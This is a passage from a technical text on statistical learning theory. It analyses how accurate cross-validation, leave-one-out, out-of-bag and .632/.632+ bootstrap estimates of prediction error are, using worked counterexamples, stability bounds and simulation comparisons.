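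If the label counts are not tied, one label leads by at least two, so removing a single example cannot change which label is most common. Every fold model then makes the same prediction as the full-sample model, so the leave-one-out estimate equals the training error.

The probability of a tie is approximately √(2/(πn)), which is 0.080 at n = 100, 0.025 at n = 1,000 and still 0.0008 at a million. (With n odd, the same failure occurs when the positives lead by one, because the rule settles ties in favour of 0.)

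Kearns and Ron use this example to show that their bound needs its factor 1/δ. Under an exponential bound such as 2·exp(−c·n·t²), with c fixed, the probability of an error of 0.5 would fall exponentially in n, but in the example it falls only like 1/√n. So no such bound for leave-one-out can hold for every learner, or even for every ERM over a class of VC dimension 1. In the running case, this matters only for small δ. In the example, t must be at least about 0.035 at δ = 0.05, but at least 0.5 at δ = 0.02.

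Samples with a tie contribute 0.25 times the probability of a tie to the mean squared error, and the other samples contribute 1/(4n), the variance of the share of positive labels. At n = 100 the total is 0.0199 + 0.0025 = 0.0224.

The training error differs from the leave-one-out estimate only at a tie, where the training error is exactly right, so its mean squared error is 1/(4n). At n = 1,000, leave-one-out takes 1,000 extra training runs and has a mean squared error 26 times that of the training error. The sanity-check bound does not rule this out, because it compares leave-one-out with the worst-case bound for training error rather than with the training error's actual accuracy on a given problem.

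### The covariance between folds

Nachum and colleagues extend the calculation to any number of folds in their 2026 paper. Since the risk is always 0.5 and the estimate is unbiased, the mean squared error is the variance of the average over folds:

MSE = 1/(4n) + (1 − 1/k)·Cov,

where Cov is the covariance between the average losses of two folds. The first term is the error of a test on n independent examples, and the second is the cost of using the same data for training and testing.

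The covariance follows in four steps:

1. Let X be the number of positive labels in a fold of m examples. The fold's average loss is X/m if its model predicts 0, and 1 − X/m if it predicts 1. Both cases fit the form ½ + φψ, where φ = 1 − 2X/m depends only on the fold, and ψ, which is −½ or ½, depends only on the model's training data.
2. For two folds, the covariance is the expectation of φ₁ψ₁φ₂ψ₂. The model tested on fold 1 has trained on fold 2 and on the n − 2m examples outside both folds, and the other model has trained on fold 1 and the same n − 2m examples. Regroup the product as (φ₁ψ₂)(φ₂ψ₁). The factor φ₁ψ₂ then depends only on fold 1 and the shared examples, and φ₂ψ₁ only on fold 2 and the shared examples.
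3. Given the shared examples, these two factors are independent and have the same distribution, so their expected product is the square of their common mean. The covariance is the average of that square and is never negative.
4. The size of the common mean is half the probability that one label in the fold is decisive, meaning that the fold's other m − 1 labels and the shared labels leave the majority to depend on it.

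Squaring this and averaging over the shared examples gives

Cov = 2^(−n) · Σ C(m − 1, j)² · C(n − 2m, ⌊(n − m)/2⌋ − j),

where j runs from 0 to m − 1, C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, and ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down.

| Scheme | Cov, n = 100 | MSE, n = 100 | MSE, n = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 0.0032 | 0.0041 | 0.00041 |
| 10-fold | 0.0040 | 0.0061 | 0.00060 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.0201 | 0.0224 | 0.0066 |
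| Independent test set of size n | none | 0.0025 | 0.00025 |

At n = 100, the root-mean-square error is 0.064 for two folds, 0.078 for ten and 0.150 for leave-one-out.

The fourth step explains why leave-one-out does so badly. Two folds of 50 share no examples, so the probability that a given label is decisive is always 0.11, and its square is 0.013. With leave-one-out, the 98 shared labels determine whether the remaining label is decisive, so the probability equals 1 for 8% of samples and 0 for the rest. The average of its square is then 0.08, over six times as large, even though a label is decisive less often.

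### How close the stability bounds come

The majority classifier also shows how loose the upper bounds based on average stability can be. At n = 1,000, removing an example changes the classifier's prediction with probability 0.0126, since this happens only when the labels tie and the removed example is negative. Lei's bound on the mean squared error of leave-one-out is then 0.077, nearly twelve times the true value, and it gives a t above 1.

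Kumar and colleagues' theorem does better for leave-one-out, giving 0.013, about twice the true value. But for ten folds it gives 0.012, 20 times the true value, and for two folds the factor is 22. Nachum and colleagues show that the factor for two folds grows like √n. The theorem is based on the effect of replacing one example, so it does not account for the benefit of larger folds.

For the majority classifier, fewer folds improve the cross-validation estimate, but extending bounds based on hypothesis stability to k folds suggests the opposite. This is because removing a larger fold changes the majority more often, with probability of order 1/√k. Nachum and colleagues therefore propose this classifier as a benchmark that any tight analysis of cross-validation should explain.

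### A limit for every empirical risk minimiser

The result for the majority classifier also holds for every ERM over a class of at least two classifiers. Two different classifiers disagree at some point x₀. Let every example have the feature x₀ and a label decided by a fair coin flip. Minimising training error then means predicting the majority label at x₀, and ties affect only lower-order terms.

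For every ERM and every k, there is a distribution on which the mean squared error of k-fold cross-validation is at least of order √k/n. Under coin-flip labels, the covariance is about 0.11·√k/n when there are many folds and each is large, and 0.20·√k/n for leave-one-out. A test on n independent examples has a mean squared error of order 1/n.

For large n, two folds are the best choice on this distribution, but the estimate's mean squared error is still about 1 + 2/π ≈ 1.64 times that of an independent test set of size n. In the running case, a two-fold estimate is then as accurate as a test on about 610 independent examples. A ten-fold estimate is as accurate as a test on about 420, and a leave-one-out estimate as a test on only 38.

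These figures are for one unfavourable distribution. If 60% of the labels are positive, the probability that 1,000 labels split evenly is below one in a billion, and leave-one-out is about as accurate as 1,000 independent tests. The lower bound rules out a better guarantee that holds for every distribution, but it does not mean the estimate is this poor on a typical problem.

The √k/n bound also does not depend on the richness of the class, which can affect the error of the estimate. For any d, Kearns and Ron construct a class of VC dimension d and an ERM for which the leave-one-out estimate is off by order d/n with at least some constant probability. Their upper bound is of order √(d/n), so a gap remains between the two bounds.

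Learners that do not minimise training error can do worse. The 2025 paper by Nachum and colleagues describes a learner that divides the number of positive labels by √m, rounds down, and predicts 0 if the result is even and 1 if it is odd. Its prediction therefore switches each time the count grows by about √m. The number of positives in a fold typically varies by about half that much, so a fold often affects the prediction, however many other examples there are.

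On coin-flip labels, the covariance between the error estimates from two folds of m examples is about 0.042/m for large m, whatever the total number of examples n. The variance of a single fold's estimate is 0.25/m, so averaging over folds cannot reduce the mean squared error below about a sixth of that. With 10,000 examples in 100 folds, the mean squared error is about 0.00044. A hold-out test on a single fold of 100 examples would give 0.0025, and averaging 100 independent folds would give 0.000025. With k folds, the mean squared error is therefore of order k/n, the same order as for a single fold, which is consistent with Blum and colleagues' comparison with hold-out.

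### Why no number of folds is best

The same paper splits the mean squared error into parts that respond differently to k:

MSE = E[(average risk of the fold models − R(A(S)))²] + (1 − 1/k)·Cov + σ²/n + correction.

The first term, which Nachum and colleagues call squared loss stability, measures how far the average risk of the fold models is from the risk of the full-sample model. Here σ² is the average variance of a single test loss given the model. The correction is small when the risk varies little from one training set to another. For the majority classifier on coin-flip labels, squared loss stability and the correction are both zero and σ² is ¼, which gives the earlier formula.

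Squared loss stability is the term that matters for the learner that looks for a hidden subset of 950 binary features. The learner's risk is 0, but its ten-fold estimate is near 0.5, so the estimate's mean squared error is about 0.25. With 25 folds, each model trains on 960 examples and finds the right subset with probability above 99.9%. With leave-one-out, the learner almost never fails to find the subset, so the mean squared error is practically zero.

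With n = 1,000, increasing the number of folds from ten to 1,000 therefore removes nearly all the error for this learner, but multiplies the mean squared error by 11 for the majority classifier. Both learners are empirical risk minimisers.

### Whether the risk must be stable

It seems obvious that cross-validation can be accurate only if the fold models have about the same risk as the full-sample model. Kearns and Ron state this as a theorem for leave-one-out, claiming that if removing an example often changes the risk substantially, the estimate must have a substantial error.

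Their proof uses the fact that the leave-one-out estimate has expectation μ(n − 1), so its expected error is μ(n − 1) − μ(n). They suppose that removing an example raises the risk by at least b with probability at least a/2, and conclude that the expected error is at least ab/2. This does not follow, because removing an example may lower the risk on other samples, and the two effects can cancel. Nachum and colleagues point out this mistake and give a counterexample.

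In the counterexample, x is uniform between 0 and 1, and the label is 1 when x > ½. Let p be the fraction of the full sample labelled 1. When the learner receives all n examples, it predicts 1 for x between ½ − p/2 and 1 − p/2, and 0 elsewhere. When it receives fewer, it predicts 0 everywhere.

Every fold model then misclassifies exactly the positive examples, so the cross-validation estimate is p. The full-sample model wrongly predicts 1 on an interval of length p/2 just below ½ and 0 on another of the same length just below 1, so its risk is also p and the estimate is exact on every sample. However, the fold models all have risk ½, which differs from p by an average of 0.25 at n = 2 and 0.013 at n = 1,000.

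The learner is contrived, and a weaker form of the claim still holds. If the risk hardly varies between training sets of the same size, the fold models' average risk is close to μ(n − m) and the full-sample model's risk is close to μ(n). The estimate's mean squared error is at least its squared bias, which is (μ(n − m) − μ(n))². In the abstract of the 1999 journal version of their paper, Kearns and Ron also make a weaker claim, that "some form of error stability" is necessary.

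### The algorithm risk is harder to bound

The limits so far concern the risk of trained models. Luo and Barber prove a limit for the algorithm risk that applies to cross-validation and any other procedure that evaluates an algorithm only by running it. They write N for the number of available examples and n for the size of the training sets over which the algorithm risk μ(n) averages. In the running case, ten-fold cross-validation has N = 1,000 and n = 900.

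They consider tests of whether μ(n) is below some threshold τ. A black-box test works as follows:

1. Build a training set of any finite size from the N examples, by taking a subset, resampling, altering examples or simulating new ones.
2. Run the algorithm on it and examine the resulting model in any way.
3. Repeat as often as desired, choosing each new training set in the light of all earlier results, and stop after finitely many rounds.
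4. Answer 1, meaning "μ(n) is below τ", or 0.

The definition excludes only theoretical knowledge of the algorithm, such as knowledge gained by reading its code. The test must be valid, meaning that it returns 1 with probability at most δ for every algorithm and distribution with μ(n) ≥ τ. Its power is the probability that it returns 1 when μ(n) < τ.

For losses between 0 and some fixed limit, and an infinite set of possible examples, Luo and Barber prove that

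power ≤ δ·(1 + (τ′ − μ(n))/(R_max − τ′))^(N/n), with τ′ = τ·(1 + (1/δ − 1)/N),

provided that τ′ is below R_max, the largest risk that any model can have on the distribution. The ratio N/n is in the exponent, so the bound stays near δ unless there are several times as many examples as each training set needs.

In an easy case, the algorithm always returns a perfect classifier and the test only has to determine whether its risk is below 0.5. With δ = 0.05 and N = 1,000, τ′ is 0.5095. A classifier that reverses every label has risk 1, so R_max = 1, and the expression in brackets is 2.04. Raising it to the power 1,000/900 and multiplying by 0.05 gives 0.11, so no valid black-box test can detect that this algorithm's risk is below 0.5 more than about 11% of the time. For the bound to allow a power of 80%, N would have to be about 3,600, or the test would have to concern training sets of at most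 about 257 examples.

A crude test comes close to this limit. It trains one model on 900 examples and evaluates it on one more. If the prediction is right, the test returns 1 with probability 0.1, and otherwise it returns 0. When μ(900) ≥ 0.5, it returns 1 with probability at most 0.05, so it is valid. Its power for the perfect algorithm is 10%. Cross-validation, resampling and simulated data together could raise this power by at most about one percentage point.

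If the loss has no upper limit, the power is at most δ, so no valid test does better than answering at random.

### A rare example that changes everything

The proof relies on a data point so rare that the test is unlikely to use it. Suppose this point makes up 0.29% of all examples. An algorithm returns a perfect classifier unless its training set contains the point, in which case it returns the reverse classifier, which is always wrong.

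With probability 0.055, a sample of 1,000 does not contain the point, in which case all ten fold models are perfect and the ten-fold estimate is 0. But a random training set of 900 contains the point with probability 0.93, so the algorithm risk μ(900) is 0.93. Any tail bound on the distance between the ten-fold estimate and μ(900) that holds for every learner must therefore allow a deviation t of at least 0.92 at δ = 0.05.

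The bound of 0.136 around the average risk of the fold models still holds, because the fold models trained on these samples have true risk 0. The full-sample model also has true risk 0, so someone who deploys it is no worse off. But a researcher who reports that the algorithm performs well on this distribution is wrong, because it would fail when trained on most other samples of this size.

A better-designed test could expose the algorithm by including the point in a simulated training set, but with infinitely many possible examples, there is always one that a given test is very unlikely to include. Luo and Barber choose such a point, alter the algorithm to fail when its training set contains that point, and slightly increase the point's probability in the distribution. Unless the point appears, the test behaves the same for the original and altered algorithms. The test is allowed to return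 1 only rarely for the altered algorithm, so it cannot return 1 often for the original.

The same limit applies to comparing two algorithms, because the pair can be treated as a single algorithm that returns two models, with a loss that depends on the difference between their losses. Suppose that one algorithm's error rate is 10 percentage points lower than another's when both train on 900 examples, and that a perfect classifier exists. With 1,000 examples and δ = 0.05, a valid black-box test has at most a 5.7% chance of detecting that the first algorithm is better.

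### Why moderate stability does not help

Luo and Barber then ask whether it helps to know that the algorithm is stable. They use the L_q stability coefficients β₁ and β₂, and prove that for a deterministic algorithm

E|R(A(S)) − μ(n)| ≤ 2n·β₁ and √(E[(R(A(S)) − μ(n))²]) ≤ √n·β₂.

If β₁ is much smaller than 1/n, or β₂ is much smaller than 1/√n, nearly all training sets of size n give models with the same risk. A hold-out test of one model is then enough to estimate the algorithm risk. Uniform stability of 1/n implies that β₂ is at most 1/n, which is in this range. That is why it could give a bound of 0.086 around the algorithm risk.

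Outside this range, for losses between 0 and 1, the limit on the test's power is exactly the same whether the test must be valid for all algorithms, only for those with β₁ ≤ 2/n, or only for those with β₂ ≤ 2/√n. There is no intermediate range in which more stability gradually makes the problem easier.

The algorithm with the rare point shows why. Removing an example changes the fitted model only if that example is the only copy of the rare point in the training set. At n = 900 this has probability 0.0002, well below 1/n, so the algorithm is quite stable on average. But its risk is 0 on some training sets and 1 on others, and this cannot be detected from a sample that lacks the point.

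For this same algorithm, with 1,000 examples and δ = 0.05, Lei's bound puts the leave-one-out estimate within 0.20 of the risk of the full-sample model. Average stability can therefore give a guarantee for the fitted model without giving one for the algorithm. The guarantee for bagged models also covers only the fitted model. With 500 of the 1,000 examples in each resample, β₂ is at most 0.016, so √n·β₂ could be as large as about 0.5, which is too large for a useful guarantee on the algorithm risk.

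### Testing stability itself

When a guarantee depends on stability, checking that stability on the data can also be nearly impossible. Kim and Barber (2021), in *Black-box tests for algorithmic stability*, prove this for the case where the data are no more plentiful than the training sets in question. They count an algorithm as stable if removing one of n training examples changes its prediction at a fresh point by more than ε with probability at most p. Such a test cannot check uniform stability, because that depends on all possible data sets, including those the distribution is unlikely to produce.

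Let p* be the true probability of such a change. For real-valued features and responses, a black-box test that wrongly declares an algorithm stable with probability at most δ has

power ≤ δ·((1 − p*)/(1 − p))^κ,

where κ is the smaller of two ratios: labelled examples to n, and all examples, with or without labels, to n + 1. If κ = 1, δ = 0.05 and p = 0.1, a test can recognise an algorithm whose predictions never change by more than ε with probability at most 5.6%.

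When κ = 1, the best possible test needs only two training runs, one on all n examples and one on n − 1. Further runs on resampled or simulated data do not increase its power. Knowing that the algorithm returns only simple models, such as linear or even constant ones, does not help much either, because the way it chooses among them can still be arbitrarily complicated.

The limit on power reaches 1 at p = 0.1 only when κ is about 28, which means 28,000 labelled examples for training sets of 1,000. The bounds in the running case usually require much greater stability. Certifying that a prediction changes with probability at most 1/n would take about three million labelled examples.

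These impossibility results assume infinitely many possible examples. With a finite number, one could in principle run the algorithm on every possible training set, but this would take far too much computation. *Is Algorithmic Stability Testable?* (2024) therefore studies tests with a limited computing budget. It finds that stability is hard to test even when the tests can inspect the formula of each fitted model.

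The stability that a tail bound requires must therefore usually be proved for the algorithm, as it has been for ridge regression, nearest neighbours and bagging. Bax and Kooti's bound uses how often the full-sample model disagrees with the fold models on new inputs. This is much easier to measure because those models already exist, whereas stability depends on what the algorithm would do with other data.

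## Bootstrap estimates of prediction error and what can be proved about them

Bootstrap estimates of risk differ in which examples they use for testing and in how they account for each bootstrap sample containing only about 63.2% of the distinct examples. We write S*ᵦ for the b-th of B bootstrap samples of size n, and fᵦ for the model trained on it.

The single-nearest-neighbour rule on coin-flip labels shows the differences. As before, the features are continuous and carry no information about the labels, so the rule has training error 0 and risk 0.5.

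### Testing on the whole sample

The simple bootstrap tests each fᵦ on all n original examples and averages the results:

simple bootstrap = (1/B)·Σᵦ (1/n)·Σᵢ ℓ(fᵦ, zᵢ).

With the nearest-neighbour rule, fᵦ makes mistakes only on examples it was not trained on, so the estimate has expectation 0.368 × 0.5 = 0.184, the same as for the memorising classifier.

Efron (1983), in *Estimating the Error Rate of a Prediction Rule*, instead used the bootstrap to estimate the optimism of the training error, which is the amount by which it falls short of the risk:

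1. Compute the training error of the full-sample model.
2. For each fᵦ, compute its average loss on the original sample S and subtract its average loss on its own training sample S*ᵦ.
3. Average these differences over the B replicates and add the result to the training error.

In one of Efron's experiments, with a linear classifier, two features and 14 examples, the true optimism was about 0.09. The simple bootstrap implied an optimism of only 0.024, while this correction gave 0.080. But for the nearest-neighbour rule, every training error in the procedure is zero, so the corrected estimate is again 0.184.

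The optimism correction remains common in medicine. Takano, Nishida and colleagues (2026), in *Estimand-specific bootstrap confidence intervals after optimism correction for prediction models*, describe when it works in large samples. If performance varies smoothly with the data and the correction shrinks faster than 1/√n, the leading-order error in estimating the full-sample model's risk comes only from evaluating that model on finitely many examples. The nearest-neighbour rule violates the second condition, because its correction stays at 0.184 however large n is.

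### Testing on the examples left out

Efron and Tibshirani use the name "leave-one-out bootstrap" for the out-of-bag average described earlier, which averages the errors at each example and then averages over examples. In the nearest-neighbour case, its expectation is 0.5, which is correct.

Efron and Tibshirani describe this estimate as a smoothed version of leave-one-out cross-validation. With the nearest-neighbour rule, leave-one-out cross-validation predicts the label of each example from the closest other example. In the bootstrap version, the closest other example is present in the bootstrap sample, and so determines the prediction, with probability 0.632. The second closest determines it with probability 0.233, and the third with probability 0.086. The loss at each example is therefore a weighted average over several neighbours.

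When labels are coin flips, whether one pair of labels differs is uncorrelated with whether another pair does, so the variance is easy to bound. With very many replicates and n = 1,000, the standard deviation of the leave-one-out bootstrap estimate is at most about 0.015. The same argument gives a bound of 0.022 for leave-one-out cross-validation.

The drawback is that the models are weaker than the full-sample model. A bootstrap sample of 1,000 has about 632 distinct examples, but the repeats make it less informative than 632 independent ones. For instance, its mean has about twice the variance of the mean of 1,000 independent examples, or about the same variance as the mean of 500. Efron and Tibshirani report that the estimate agrees closely with cross-validation that trains on half the data.

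### The .632 and .632+ estimators

Efron's .632 estimator mixes the leave-one-out bootstrap, which is usually too high, with the training error, which is usually too low:

.632 estimate = 0.368 × training error + 0.632 × leave-one-out bootstrap.

The weights come from a rough argument about distance. Measure how far a test point lies from the training set by the probability Δ of the smallest neighbourhood around it that contains a training point. With n training points, the chance that a neighbourhood of probability Δ contains none of them is about e^(−nΔ), so the average distance is 1/n. With 0.632n distinct points it is 1/(0.632n). The training error is the error at distance zero. If the expected error rises from there in a straight line with slope β, then

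risk ≈ training error + β/n,

leave-one-out bootstrap ≈ training error + β/(0.632n).

Eliminating β gives the .632 formula. The nearest-neighbour rule violates the straight-line assumption. With coin-flip labels, its error is 0 at distance zero and 0.5 at any other distance, so the .632 estimate has expectation 0.316.

Their .632+ estimator gives the training error less weight when the learner overfits. It uses the no-information rate γ̂, an estimate of the error the full-sample model would have if features and labels were independent. To compute γ̂, one pairs the features of every example with the label of every example and averages the loss over all n² pairs. The relative overfitting rate and the new weight are

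R̂ = (leave-one-out bootstrap − training error)/(γ̂ − training error),

ŵ = 0.632/(1 − 0.368·R̂),

and the estimate is (1 − ŵ) × training error + ŵ × leave-one-out bootstrap. With no overfitting, R̂ is 0 and the formula reduces to .632. When R̂ is 1, the training error drops out. Efron and Tibshirani also cap the leave-one-out bootstrap at γ̂, and set R̂ to 0 if the training error is at least as large as either quantity.

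For the nearest-neighbour rule on coin-flip labels, γ̂ is just under 0.5 and R̂ is near 1. The cap makes .632+ slightly too low on average, about 0.49 at n = 1,000. The downward bias is larger at n = 20 in Efron and Tibshirani's simulation of this case with two features.

| Estimate of a risk of 0.5 | Expectation, n = 1,000 | Simulated mean, n = 20 | Root-mean-square error, n = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
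| Simple bootstrap | 0.184 | – | – |
| Optimism correction | 0.184 | 0.180 | 0.322 |
| .632 | 0.316 | 0.320 | 0.190 |
| .632+ | about 0.49 | 0.439 | 0.092 |
| Leave-one-out bootstrap | 0.5 | 0.507 | 0.097 |
| Leave-one-out cross-validation | 0.5 | 0.513 | 0.136 |

As the sample grows, the simple bootstrap and .632 estimates concentrate around the wrong values. A distribution-free tail bound at δ = 0.05 must therefore allow a deviation t of at least about 0.32 for the simple bootstrap and 0.18 for .632 at every large n, so t cannot shrink to zero.

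No such guarantee is possible for .632+ either, although it gets this case right. Suppose the label is 1 with probability 0.9 when x > ½ and with probability 0.1 otherwise. For large n, the nearest-neighbour rule then has risk 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18, and the leave-one-out bootstrap estimate is also 0.18. The training error is 0 and γ̂ is 0.5, so R̂ is 0.36, ŵ is 0.73 and the .632+ estimate is 0.13. This is too low because the correction removes the bias only when the features are useless, and here x helps predict the label.

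Contrived learners cause larger errors. Kohavi (1995), in *A Study of Cross-Validation and Bootstrap for Accuracy Estimation and Model Selection*, notes that a learner that memorises its training set can push the .632 estimate in either direction by changing its predictions on those points. If every label is 0 and the learner predicts 1 at its training points but 0 everywhere else, its risk is 0, while .632 and .632+ both return 0.368.

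### More replicates or more data

A bootstrap estimate varies because the replicates are random draws from the sample and because the sample is itself a random draw from the population. Only the first source of variation disappears as the number of replicates, B, grows.

Given the sample, the replicates are independent, so Hoeffding's inequality applies to the average of their B separate error rates. With probability at least 95%, that average is within 0.19 of its limit as B grows for B = 50, and within 0.043 for B = 1,000. In practice the replicates vary much less than the bound allows. With 50 replicates and small samples, Efron and Tibshirani typically found that the estimate had a standard deviation of about 0.02 from resampling and 0.10 in total. Infinitely many replicates would have reduced the total only to 0.098.

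Stability bounds for bagged predictions separate in the same way. *Algorithmic stability implies training-conditional coverage for distribution-free prediction methods* (2023) bounds the average change in a bagged prediction between 0 and 1 when m examples join the original n:

√(m/(4n) · N/(n + 1 − N)) + 1/√B,

where N is the number of examples in each bag. With n = 1,000, N = 500 and m = 1, the first term is 0.016 for every B, and the second falls below it only after about 4,000 bags. The finite-B results of Soloff, Barber and Willett in *Bagging Provides Assumption-free Stability* also have a separate resampling term, of order 1/√B.

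Bootstrap estimates can also remain biased with infinitely many replicates, and not only for learners that memorise. Park and Lee (2026), in *Single-fit inference for the realized prediction error of a logistic model*, study unpenalised logistic regression with Gaussian features whose number grows in proportion to n. They prove that the optimism correction, out-of-bag validation and .632 can all remain biased in the limit.

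Part of the reason is that resampling makes the problem harder by raising the ratio of features to distinct patients. With 100 features and 1,000 patients, the ratio is 0.10 in the full data and 0.158 in a bootstrap sample. Ten-fold cross-validation raises it only to 0.111, and using more folds brings it closer to 0.10, but using more bootstrap replicates does not lower it. The repeated patients also distort the optimism correction, because the patient in a randomly chosen entry of a bootstrap sample appears in that sample twice on average.

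Park and Lee evaluated the limiting bias numerically in 48 settings with between 0.02 and 0.2 features per patient. In ten of them, the bootstrap fits do not exist in the limit because the features separate the two classes perfectly. In the other 38, the optimism correction overestimates the AUC (the probability that a random case receives a higher score than a random non-case) by up to 0.101. For the Brier loss (the mean squared difference between predicted probability and outcome), the bias is always below 5% of the true value.

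### A tail bound for out-of-bag tests

A distribution-free guarantee is available if we test only on left-out examples and drop the training error. Suppose we choose which sample positions each replicate will draw before looking at the data. Replicate b then leaves out a known set of mᵦ examples. These form a hold-out set for fᵦ, which has not trained on any of them, whether or not its training sample contains repeats.

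Let Dᵦ be the average loss of fᵦ on its left-out examples minus its risk. Hoeffding's lemma gives

E[e^(λDᵦ)] ≤ e^(λ²/(8mᵦ)).

The replicates depend on one another through the shared data, but the convexity argument used for k folds allows any dependence. If m is the smallest of the mᵦ, then

P(|average out-of-bag error − average risk of the bootstrap models| ≥ t) ≤ 2·exp(−2mt²).

With m = 368 and δ = 0.05, this gives t = 0.071. The actual counts vary across replicates with a standard deviation of about 10, so the smallest of 50 is usually near 345, which gives t = 0.073. Hölder's inequality avoids this small loss by allowing t to be the average of the replicates' half-widths √(ln(2/δ)/(2mᵦ)).

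This estimate averages the losses within each replicate, then averages over replicates. The leave-one-out bootstrap first averages each example's losses over the replicates that leave it out, then averages over examples, so a loss counts slightly more when few replicates leave out its example. These weights depend only on the draws, not on the data, so the argument still works if the target is a weighted average of the models' risks. With 50 replicates, t is about 0.072.

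The bound does not depend on B, the number of replicates, so a single replicate has the same guarantee as a thousand. This is a weakness of the argument, which allows for all replicates being wrong at once. If the learner ignores its data and always returns the same classifier, the average over many replicates approaches that classifier's mean loss on all 1,000 examples, for which Hoeffding's inequality gives a bound of 0.043.

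The bootstrap's half-width of 0.071 is much smaller than the 0.136 for ten-fold cross-validation, mainly because each model is tested on more examples, which leaves fewer for training. Two-fold cross-validation has a half-width of 0.061 with 500 training examples per model, which are roughly as useful for training as a bootstrap sample. Repeated random splits into 632 training and 368 test examples have the same bound as the bootstrap, and their training sets contain no repeats. So there is no reason to prefer the bootstrap to random splitting for a distribution-free guarantee.

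This bound does not cover the model trained on the full sample, which usually, but not always, has lower risk than the bootstrap models. The .632 estimator mixes in the training error to correct for the bootstrap models' higher risk, but this makes the guarantee too loose to be useful. The training error can be off by as much as 1, so the provable margin for the .632 estimator with 50 replicates is 0.368 + 0.632 × 0.072, or about 0.41.

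*Asymptotics of Cross-Validated Risk Estimation in Estimator Selection and Performance Assessment* (Dudoit and van der Laan, 2003) includes bootstrap procedures in a general framework that also averages the loss within each split first. Its results on estimating risk are for large samples and require the test sets to grow with n. This requirement excludes leave-one-out cross-validation but not out-of-bag test sets, which contain about 0.368n observations.

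### The out-of-bag error of a bagged ensemble

When the bootstrap models form an ensemble, such as a random forest, the usual out-of-bag error differs from the leave-one-out bootstrap estimate. For each example, the models that did not train on it vote on its label or average their predictions, and the out-of-bag error is the average loss of these combined predictions. The leave-one-out bootstrap instead averages the losses of the separate models.

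When labels are coin flips, the out-of-bag error of bagged nearest neighbours has expectation 0.5, because an example's own label does not affect the vote. With very many models, this error equals the leave-one-out cross-validation error of the single-nearest-neighbour rule, because the closest other example decides 63.2% of the votes, a majority. Voting therefore removes the smoothing that averaging the losses provides.

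The out-of-bag error can also reproduce the worst failure of leave-one-out. This happens with the majority classifier, with ties broken at random, when a sample of 1,000 coin-flip labels contains exactly 500 of each. Each model trained without a given example uses a bootstrap sample drawn from the other 999, of which 499 have the same label as that example and 500 have the opposite label. About 51.3% of these models predict the opposite label, so with enough models the vote is wrong at every example, and the out-of-bag error is 1 although the risk is 0.5.

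Tied samples have probability 0.025, so a distribution-free bound for the out-of-bag error of very large ensembles needs t ≥ 0.5 at δ = 0.02. More replicates make the estimate worse on these samples, because resampling noise hides part of the effect in smaller ensembles. With 500 models, the out-of-bag error on a tied sample averages about 0.63.

The errors of the ensemble's members still give a bound on the ensemble's risk. For a convex loss between 0 and 1, averaging the predictions again cannot raise the risk above the members' average. With probability at least 95%, the ensemble's risk is therefore at most the members' average out-of-bag error plus 0.064, the one-sided margin for 368 test examples. For a majority vote between two classes, the bound doubles, as in the k-fold case. If the members' out-of-bag errors average 0.10, the bound for the vote is 2 × (0.10 + 0.064), or about 0.33.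 Unlike the bound for a model retrained on all the data, this one covers a predictor that people deploy.

Another approach is to use PAC-Bayesian upper bounds on the risk of a predictor that picks an ensemble member at random from a distribution that may depend on the data. *On PAC-Bayesian Bounds for Random Forests* (2018) applies this approach to random forests.

### Simulated comparisons with cross-validation

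The evidence for the bootstrap comes mostly from simulations, and the early ones used very small samples. Efron ran five experiments with 14 or 20 examples. Four applied Fisher's linear discriminant, which separates two classes with a straight line or plane, to Gaussian data. Each of these had 100 trials, with 200 bootstrap replicates per trial. The fifth used logistic regression with stepwise selection among four features, and had 171 trials with 100 replicates per trial. The results, converted to root-mean-square errors, were as follows.

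| Experiment | Training error | Leave-one-out cross-validation | Optimism correction | .632 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, 2 features, n = 14 | 0.149 | 0.144 | 0.134 | 0.117 |
| Linear, 2 features, n = 20 | 0.116 | 0.122 | 0.110 | 0.097 |
| Linear, 5 features, n = 14 | 0.208 | 0.147 | 0.145 | 0.112 |
| Linear, 5 features, n = 20 | 0.158 | 0.112 | 0.117 | 0.097 |
| Stepwise logistic, n = 20 | 0.136 | 0.167 | 0.109 | 0.098 |

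Cross-validation was nearly unbiased but so variable that in two experiments it did worse than the training error. The .632 estimator was the most accurate of these four in every experiment, but Efron recommended it only with caution because it had the weakest theoretical justification, and he left open the possibility that its success was "a fluke". None of these learners fits its training data perfectly, so the experiments did not test the case in which .632 fails.

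Later studies did find the bias. *Estimating the Accuracy of Learned Concepts* (Bailey and Elkan, 1993) tested FOIL, a program that learns logical rules, and found .632 less variable than cross-validation but systematically biased. Kohavi's study was much larger, with over half a million training runs of naive Bayes, a simple probabilistic classifier, and C4.5, which builds decision trees. It used six real data sets and one with random labels. Kohavi estimated the true accuracy from 500 random hold-out splits and computed each resampling estimate on 50 training sets.

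The .632 estimate had low variance throughout and almost no bias on three of the real data sets. But on a data set of vehicle outlines it overestimated the accuracy of C4.5 by 9.8 percentage points, which is more than the distribution-free margin of 7.1 points for out-of-bag tests at n = 1,000. It was also far too optimistic on the random labels. Cross-validation was pessimistic with two or five folds, but with ten folds the bias was mostly small. Kohavi recommended ten-fold cross-validation for choosing between models, with each class in about the same proportion in every fold.

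Efron and Tibshirani designed .632+ in response to such failures and compared it with cross-validation in 24 experiments. These covered linear and quadratic discriminants, nearest neighbours and decision trees, on simulated and real data with 14 to 100 training examples. The median ratio of the root-mean-square error of .632+ to that of leave-one-out cross-validation was 0.78. Part of the gain came from the cap at γ̂, especially in the seven experiments where the features were useless and the cap was close to the true error.

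Leave-one-out is also easy to beat, because its estimates vary so much for unstable classifiers. Efron and Tibshirani included five-fold cross-validation repeated over ten random partitions, which takes the same 50 training runs as their bootstrap. In four experiments that applied the single-nearest-neighbour rule to 14 or 20 examples, the error of .632+ was 20% to 32% lower than that of leave-one-out, but only 7% to 21% lower than that of repeated five-fold cross-validation. The uncorrected leave-one-out bootstrap was about as accurate as .632+ in those experiments.

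## Using the bootstrap to bound the error of a whole class of models

The .632 and out-of-bag estimates concern the models that one learner produces. Resampling can also estimate how far training error can fall below risk anywhere in a class F of models. Write R̂(f) for the average loss of f on the sample, and let

G = sup (R(f) − R̂(f)),

where the supremum, the least upper bound, runs over all f in F. Whatever method picks f from the class, its risk is at most its training error plus G. As Bousquet (2003) explains in *New Approaches to Statistical Learning Theory*, one has to bound the gap for all models at once because nobody knows in advance which one the learner will pick. The model can therefore train on all 1,000 examples, and the guarantee covers the full-sample model directly.

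### Random signs

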